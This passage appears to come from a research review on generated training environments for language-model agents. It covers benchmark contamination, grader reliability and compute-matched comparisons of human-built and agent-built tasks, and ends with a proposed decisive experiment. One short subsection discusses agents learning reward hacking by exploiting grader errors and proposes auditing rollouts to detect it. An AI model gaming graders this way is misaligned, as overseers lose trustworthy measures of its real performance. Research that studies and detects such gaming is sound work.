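Training in a benchmark's own environments can raise the score on that benchmark much more than scores on others. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched off, on the APIGen-MT dataset, which uses the same two environments as Tau-Bench. The Tau-Bench score rose from 20.2 to 33.9, but ACEBench rose by only 1.9 points and BFCL multi-turn fell from 6.9 to 3.0. Fine-tuning on EnvScaler's transcripts instead added about 11 points on both ACEBench and BFCL multi-turn and lowered Tau-Bench by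 1.6. The Tau-Bench scores alone would make APIGen-MT look like the better dataset, although it transferred worse to the other two benchmarks.

Agent-World and EnvFactory both risk overlap between their training environments and their tests. Some of Agent-World's themes come from a directory of MCP servers, and one of its main tests, MCP-Mark, uses tools for GitHub, Notion and other products that such directories tend to list. Its example shop also closely resembles the one in τ²-Bench. EnvFactory's search agent looks for documentation of real online tools, and one of its tests, MCP-Atlas, uses real MCP servers. The 8B model's pass rate on MCP-Atlas rose from 5.2% to 13.8%, or from 15 to 40 of the 291 tasks that Xu and colleagues could run. Neither paper appears to report a check for overlap. A simple check would be to score tasks separately for servers with and without a counterpart in the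 training set.

Song and colleagues tested whether EnvScaler improves BFCL scores because its environments closely resemble those in the benchmark. They measured how similar the descriptions of EnvScaler's environments and tools were to BFCL's, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on either the more similar half or the less similar half. The two resulting models scored about the same, and both did much better than the original model. This suggests that close resemblance doesn't explain the gain. However, they compared only descriptions, not tasks or data, and didn't run this test for the other two benchmarks.

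Li and colleagues call ClawEnvKit's environments "contamination-free by construction" because the pipeline writes every task from scratch. But all 15 of its initial services, such as the mock mailbox and calendar, come from Claw-Eval. A model trained on these tasks and tested on Claw-Eval would already have used the same tools in training.

The generator may also have seen the answers during training. Karten and colleagues controlled for this with their card game, whose Python reference implementation was not in any public repository, so the coding agent could not have memorised it. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones for a similar purpose.

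### What the surveys would measure

In their survey of environment engineering, Li and colleagues list four criteria for judging an environment: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity (how closely it matches the real system). They consider methods for checking correctness well established and the other three under-researched. Their view of correctness seems too optimistic for graders, given the error rates in VerifierBench and the message task above.

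Huang and colleagues, in their survey of environment scaling, describe dimensions along which environments can improve, and group them by stage:

- Task generation: complexity, diversity, and dynamics, which means adjusting tasks to the learner.
- Execution: interactivity and realism.
- Feedback: density (how often the learner gets a score), granularity (how detailed it is), automation, objectivity and robustness.

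Both lists describe the environment, and a high rating on any item doesn't guarantee that a model will learn more. Testing whether a property affects learning requires changing it while keeping the amount of training the same. Xu and colleagues tested the realism of requests this way, fine-tuning models on 250 transcripts produced with or without the step that makes requests vaguer and more natural. With the step, BFCL multi-turn scores were 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 points higher for the three model sizes, but these differences are small enough to be chance.

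In their survey, Li and colleagues call for research on how properties of environments relate to the abilities models acquire. Without it, a developer can't tell whether to prioritize realism or variety.

### Questions that few studies test

**Reward hacking learned from generated tasks.** The training experiments on hacking described earlier don't cover agents that use tools over many steps. Song and colleagues suggest that noisy rewards are one reason their 1.7B model got slightly worse on Tau-Bench during reinforcement learning, but they don't measure the noise. Their validation curves come from generated environments, so a model that exploited the graders could score higher there too. People could check a sample of highly rewarded rollouts from the start and end of training. If the share of false successes grew, the model would be learning to exploit the graders' errors.

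**Large models.** The largest language model trained by reinforcement learning in the eight systems has 14 billion parameters. Outside those systems, DeepSeek-V3.2 is an important exception, with a clear gain from generated tasks at hundreds of billions of parameters. Results from the small models don't show a reliable trend with size. With reinforcement learning alone, EnvScaler's gains on BFCL multi-turn grew with model size, from 2.4 to 4.0 to 8.7 points, but EnvFactory's rose from 1.6 to 7.9 and then fell to 3.1.

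**Independent replication.** Other teams have trained models on SWE-smith's published coding tasks, so the evidence that the tasks are useful doesn't come only from the original paper. For tool environments, the checks described here mostly retest released models. Retesting can confirm a score, but not that the same recipe would produce an equally good model again. A full replication would also rerun the generator, since a second batch of environments might be better or worse than the first.

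**Stronger generators.** GPT-4 wrote better reward functions than GPT-3.5 in Eureka, and VerifierBench found large differences between models that write graders. Neither result shows whether a stronger model also builds environments that teach a learner more. Karten and colleagues repeated two translations with Claude models and got working programs, but a translation can at best match its original. Song and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each report only one generation set-up, so their results can't show this either. A direct test would give several generators the same themes and train copies of one learner on the same number of tasks from each. It would also have to match the tasks' pass rates, because a stronger generator might write harder tasks, and a small learner could gain less from them even if they were better made.

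## Agent-built and human-built environments at matched compute

Training copies of a learner on equal numbers of tasks is a fair way to compare generators if the tasks cost about the same to make. When people write one of the two sets, they spend working hours where an agent spends computation. "Matched compute" can then mean three things:

- At equal training compute, both learners use the same computation for rollouts and updates, and making the tasks counts as free. This shows how much a model learns from each kind of task.
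- At equal total compute, the computation for writing, filtering and searching counts too, but human hours still don't.
- At equal cost in money, everything has a price, including wages.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer trains a model on refund tasks, and training takes 5 GPU-hours per task. A human-written task costs $310. An agent uses 15 GPU-hours to write and filter a task, and a GPU-hour costs $2. With 1,000 tasks, the human-built ones raise the model's score by 5.0 points and the agent-built ones by 5.5, because the agent drafts many tasks and keeps only the best. Doubling the number of tasks adds one point.

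| What is equal | Human-built tasks | Agent-built tasks | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (5,000 GPU-hours) | 1,000 tasks, 5.0 points | 1,000 tasks, 5.5 points | Agent-built |
| Total compute (20,000 GPU-hours) | 4,000 tasks, 7.0 points | 1,000 tasks, 5.5 points | Human-built |
| Money ($40,000) | 125 tasks, 2.0 points | 1,000 tasks, 5.5 points | Agent-built |

At equal total compute, the agent uses three quarters of the budget to make tasks, so a model that learns from human-built tasks can train on four times as many. This comparison leaves out the $1.24 million in wages for the 4,000 human-built tasks. If ten models train on the same agent-built tasks, each model's share of the generation compute is only 1.5 GPU-hours per task. With 20,000 GPU-hours, each model can then train on about 3,080 tasks and gain 7.1 points, slightly more than the 7.0 points from human-built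 tasks.

The number of tokens is a better measure for matching training compute than the number of tasks or training steps, because two sets with the same number of tasks can lead to rollouts of very different lengths.

### The search behind Eureka's rewards

Eureka's final comparison uses the same training compute for GPT-4's rewards and human-written ones. Ma and colleagues trained five policies with PPO on each final reward, took each policy's best score from ten checkpoints, and averaged the five scores. The PPO settings favoured the human rewards, because the settings came with the benchmarks and suited the official rewards.

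The generated reward took up to 405 training runs, including up to 400 that Eureka used to choose it. The human reward took five, plus an unrecorded number for its designers' own trial and error. Eureka ran five searches per task, each lasting less than a day on eight A100 GPUs, so it used at most 960 GPU-hours to search for one task's reward.

The search made a large difference. Eureka's rewards were on average still worse than the human ones after the first round and overtook them only in later rounds. The search also reduces the disadvantage from the PPO settings, because it keeps whichever reward works best with those settings.

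Two details of the scoring may also favour Eureka. Taking the best of ten checkpoints helps policies whose scores fluctuate, and on the Dexterity tasks Eureka's rewards produced less smooth learning curves than the human rewards. Ma and colleagues also report the best of five searches. If they picked it by the same scores they report, chance alone could add about 1.16 standard deviations, the expected maximum of five equally good results. Their confidence intervals for the Dexterity tasks don't account for this, because the intervals come from repeated training on rewards the search had already chosen.

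The experiment lacks a control in which the human rewards get the same amount of search. A script could vary the weights and other constants of a human reward, train one policy on each of 16 versions, and continue from the best version. With five rounds and five restarts, this would use the same 400 runs as Eureka. The script would then train five new policies on the best reward. Ma and colleagues cite suitable methods from 2010 and 2019, which evolved the parameters of given reward templates. If the tuned human rewards matched Eureka's, the advantage would come from the 400 runs. If Eureka's still did better, GPT-4's ability to write new code would have added something that tuning can't. Another control would give a human expert the 400 runs and the term-by-term summaries, and record the expert's hours.

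The experiment that started Eureka from human-written rewards is a partial version of this control. The human reward replaced GPT-4's first batch, so a search of the usual five rounds would take 1 + 4 × 16 = 65 training runs instead of 80. The search improved every human reward it started from. But GPT-4 wrote all the revisions, so the experiment can't show whether a simple search over constants would have improved the human rewards as much.

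The comparison with L2R does match the amount of search. Ma and colleagues gave L2R 16 candidates in each of five runs, the same number as in Eureka's first round, and Eureka already did better after that round. Its advantage over L2R therefore doesn't depend on having more attempts.

### Text2Reward's smaller budget

Text2Reward's main comparison is closer to equal total compute, because it doesn't search through candidate rewards with a fitness function. Beyond training, generating the reward takes only a few model calls and some code repair. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings to get the best results from the expert reward, then used the same settings for the generated rewards, with five seeds each. Because these settings favored the expert reward, the generated rewards' good results on 13 of 17 tasks may understate their quality.

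Training also took much less compute than in Eureka. Training one policy on a single A10G GPU took about half an hour for MetaWorld tasks and between half an hour and ten hours for ManiSkill2 tasks, so five seeds of the slowest task took about 50 GPU-hours.

The experiments with human feedback don't match compute in the same way. A person can comment on a reward only after a policy has trained on it, so the cube-stacking reward, which was revised twice, went through three training cycles. The expert reward wasn't revised during the experiment. As with Eureka, nobody recorded how many attempts the experts needed to write their rewards. The few-shot setting also benefits from that earlier work, because it includes an expert-written example.

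| | Eureka | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on each final reward | 5, as for the human reward | 5, as for the expert reward |
| Reward that the training settings suit | Human | Expert |
| Training runs used to choose the generated reward | Up to 400 | None without feedback; one cycle before each round of feedback |
| Training runs used to choose the human reward | Unknown | Unknown |
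| Compute | Up to 960 A100 GPU-hours for the search on one task | 0.5 to 10 A10G GPU-hours per policy |

A comparison at equal cost would also have to include the time people spent describing the simulators in Python and watching the videos.

### Environment generators without a human-built baseline

*Agent-World* assumes that building environments by hand is expensive and difficult to scale. A comparison at equal cost could test this, but the results above compare its models only with proprietary models, untrained Qwen3 models and models that other teams trained in generated environments. None of these comparisons includes a learner trained in human-built environments, so the gains don't show whether such environments would have taught the model more.

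Some other experiments come closer to a matched comparison. BugPilot used equal numbers of transcripts from human-authored and inserted bugs and found almost no difference, but it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In *EnvHarness*, both versions of the environments used the same human-written graders. *From Trainee to Trainer* compared a model's choice of mazes with a random choice, not with a human curriculum. The translated simulators ran as fast as expert-written code, but that does not show whether an agent can design a better environment to learn from.

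### Four model authors, one learner

One experiment kept the learner and training settings the same and varied which language model wrote the environments, but it included no human-built environments. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on text games written by four models, including Qwen3.8-27B itself.

Each game is a Python program with a hidden state and a limit of 24 actions. In one example, the player has to find the fault in a cooling system with only a few tests and repair kits, while a temperature probe may be giving wrong readings. The author also writes a hint, and aims for a game that capable players lose without the hint and win with it. The hint lift measures how well this works:

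hint lift = success rate with the hint − success rate without it

Nine models wrote ten games each and played all 90. Four of them then wrote 200 games each for training. Jin and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each set with GRPO, without showing it any hints. The table gives the gains in points.

| Author of the games | Qwen's hint lift before training | AIME (mathematics) | ACEBench-Agent (tool use) | EvalPlus (programming) | LiveBench (mixed subjects) | Reasoning Gym (puzzles) | Mean gain |
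|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score before training) | – | 73.1 | 64.1 | 83.6 | 63.1 | 20.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | +4.2 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Harder games were not better for training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games of the nine models, but training on them produced almost no improvement. Training on the games by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best players, produced the most. This somewhat supports the idea that stronger models write better training environments, but training on Inkling-Small's games helped more than training on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, even though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the better player.

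Jin and colleagues conclude that the hint lift predicts how much a learner will gain from an author's games, but the evidence is thin. Qwen3.8-27B played each author's ten games from four starting states, so each hint lift is based on about 40 pairs of attempts. Lifts of 17.5, 10 and 5 points are net improvements in only seven, four and two attempts. With four authors, two of whom have the same hint lift, a random ranking of the gains would fit the hint lifts 8% of the time (2 of 24 orderings).

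Training was also very short. Each copy played 200 games four times, or 800 rollouts in total. At a batch size of 32, that is between 7 and 25 updates, depending on whether a batch contains 32 games or 32 rollouts. Jin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The gains were also uneven within benchmarks. After training on GPT-5.6 Sol's games, the learner's LiveBench score rose by 6.5 points in coding but fell by 2.2 in mathematics.

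The design matches the number of games and rollouts, but not the learning signal or the number of tokens used to generate the games. If the learner wins a game 85% of the time, a group of four rollouts includes both wins and losses only 48% of the time, so a copy of the learner trained on easier games would have less to learn from. To write and revise their first ten games, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 457 million tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol used 45 million.

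Generation probably took far more computation than training. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, writing 200 games would take about 890 million tokens. The learner's 800 rollouts could produce at most

800 × 24 × 2,048 ≈ 39 million tokens

The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the larger one probably includes text that GPT-5.6 Sol processed more than once. Still, at equal total compute, a learner with human-built games could train much longer than one with generated games.

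Jin and colleagues spent about $4,000 generating games for training, which is $20 per game if it paid for one set of 200 and $5 if it paid for all 800. A human-built set of 200 tasks would have cost between $40,000 and $400,000 at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

People might also contribute ideas that the models don't. Eight of the nine models used rules based on odd and even numbers in at least one of their games without being asked to. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each wrote a game about a cooling system with unreliable instruments. Adding more model authors may therefore add less variety than their number suggests.

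### Fictional worlds and real questions

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trains on human-written questions, but compares them with questions generated by fixed rules, without a language model. The rules create a world of 1,000 fictional people, write an article about each from templates, and produce questions that take up to seven steps to answer, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" A logic program computes the correct answers, which avoids errors from a model judge.

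The human-written questions come from the public datasets NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, and the learner answers them by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each set has 55,000 questions, and the search tool and training settings are the same. Each learner sees every question once, with eight rollouts per question. Kabra and colleagues trained four models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, using two seeds. Each run took up to two days on two B200 GPUs.

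The paper gives detailed F1 scores from one of the seeds for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Test | 3B, fictional worlds | 3B, real questions | 7B, fictional worlds | 7B, real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 56.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 41.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
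| SynthWorlds-RM | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 34.8 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 30.7 |
| Mean of all six | 42.8 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.7 |

Models trained on real questions scored higher on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which draw on the same 2018 Wikipedia as those training questions. Kabra and colleagues argue that training on fictional worlds prepares a model better for newer tests, where remembered facts are less useful. For the two Qwen models, the average over the other three tests supports this, but the individual results are mixed. On SynthWorlds-RM, which uses real facts, the models trained on real questions still scored slightly higher. SynthWorlds-SM has the same questions but with invented people and things, so it resembles the fictional training worlds.

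FRAMES is better evidence for the fictional worlds because it uses real Wikipedia articles from 2023. But its questions take 2 to 15 steps, while HotpotQA's take two, so the advantage may come from practising longer questions rather than from the invented facts. The researchers could separate these explanations by training on fictional questions with at most two steps.

For the other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, real questions led to better results even on the newer tests. This was the case even though training on real questions became unstable in a couple of their runs, often about halfway through. Kabra and colleagues used earlier checkpoints from those runs, so some of the models had trained on fewer real questions than planned.

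The experiment matches the number of questions, but training compute may still differ, because a seven-step question probably needs more searches, and therefore more tokens, than a two-step one. If spending were matched instead, the fictional worlds would look better than they do in the table, since extra questions are free once people have written the rules, while real-world questions need annotators.

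Neither Jin and colleagues nor Kabra and colleagues compare agent-built environments with human-built ones. None of the other studies discussed so far makes this comparison at equal total compute, though one that does may exist elsewhere.

### A decisive experiment

Customer service for online shops would be a suitable domain, because people and agents can both build the environments and a program can check the final state of the database. The experiment could go as follows:

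1. Human designers and an agent receive the same product documents and write the same number of environments and tasks. The people either work without language models or record every use of one. Otherwise the human-built set might be partly generated, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suspected of some contractors' work.
2. Both sets go through the same filter, with the same limits on the learner's pass rate. If only the agent's tasks went through a filter, a better result might be due to the filter.
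3. Copies of one model train on each set until they have used the same number of tokens. The researchers get an equal number of trial runs to tune the settings for each set, so that the settings don't favour one side as they did in Eureka and Text2Reward.
4. The trained models attempt unseen tasks from both sets, as well as tasks that a third party wrote independently. The third party's tasks should decide the result, because a model may do better on tests that resemble its own training data, as in PhantomEnvironments.
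5. Auditors check a mixed sample of tasks without knowing who wrote them. They look for correct solutions that the grader rejects and wrong ones that it accepts.
6. The researchers record all computation and working hours, including those spent on the pipeline and on tasks that the filter removes.

The audit needs a fairly large sample, because with 200 tasks from each set and an error rate of around 10%, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

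A single training run on each set would only allow a comparison at equal training compute. If the researchers trained on sets of several sizes, such as 125, 1,000 and 4,000 tasks, they could plot how the score grows with the number of tasks. They could then use these curves and the records of computation and hours to see which set is better at equal training compute, equal total compute and equal cost.

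They would also have to train enough models. If n models train on each set and their scores have a standard deviation of s, a difference between the two averages is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is larger than

t · s · √(2/n)

where t is a factor that accounts for estimating s from few models. For three models per set and a standard deviation of 2 points, this is 2.78 × 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.5 points.

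| Models trained on each set | Smallest significant difference, if s = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points |

Even if the true difference equaled the table's figure, the experiment would fail to detect it about half the time. For comparison, the best and worst authors in Environment Duels differed by 1.9 points in mean gain. If that mean varied by 2 points between training runs, confirming the difference would require training at least ten models per author.

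It matters how the researchers divide these models among batches of environments. Nine models trained on one batch would show how good that batch is, but another team or another run of the generator might produce a better or worse one. Suppose that scores vary by 1.5 points between batches and by 2 points between training runs. The average of nine models trained on one batch has a standard deviation of

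√(1.5² + 2²/9) ≈ 1.6 points

With three batches and three models for each, it falls to

√(1.5²/3 + 2²/9) ≈ 1.1 points

although the number of training runs is the same. The experiment should therefore use several human teams and several independent runs of the generator.

The training cost depends mainly on the length and number of rollouts. Training ten models on each of the two sets of 1,000 tasks would cost $9.6 million, at Mechanize's estimate of $480 per task for each model. Making the rollouts a tenth as long would reduce this to $960,000, and also using 8 rollouts per task instead of 64 would reduce it to $120,000. The human-built tasks would cost another $200,000 to $2 million, so in the cheapest version of the experiment, most of the money would go to the people writing the tasks.
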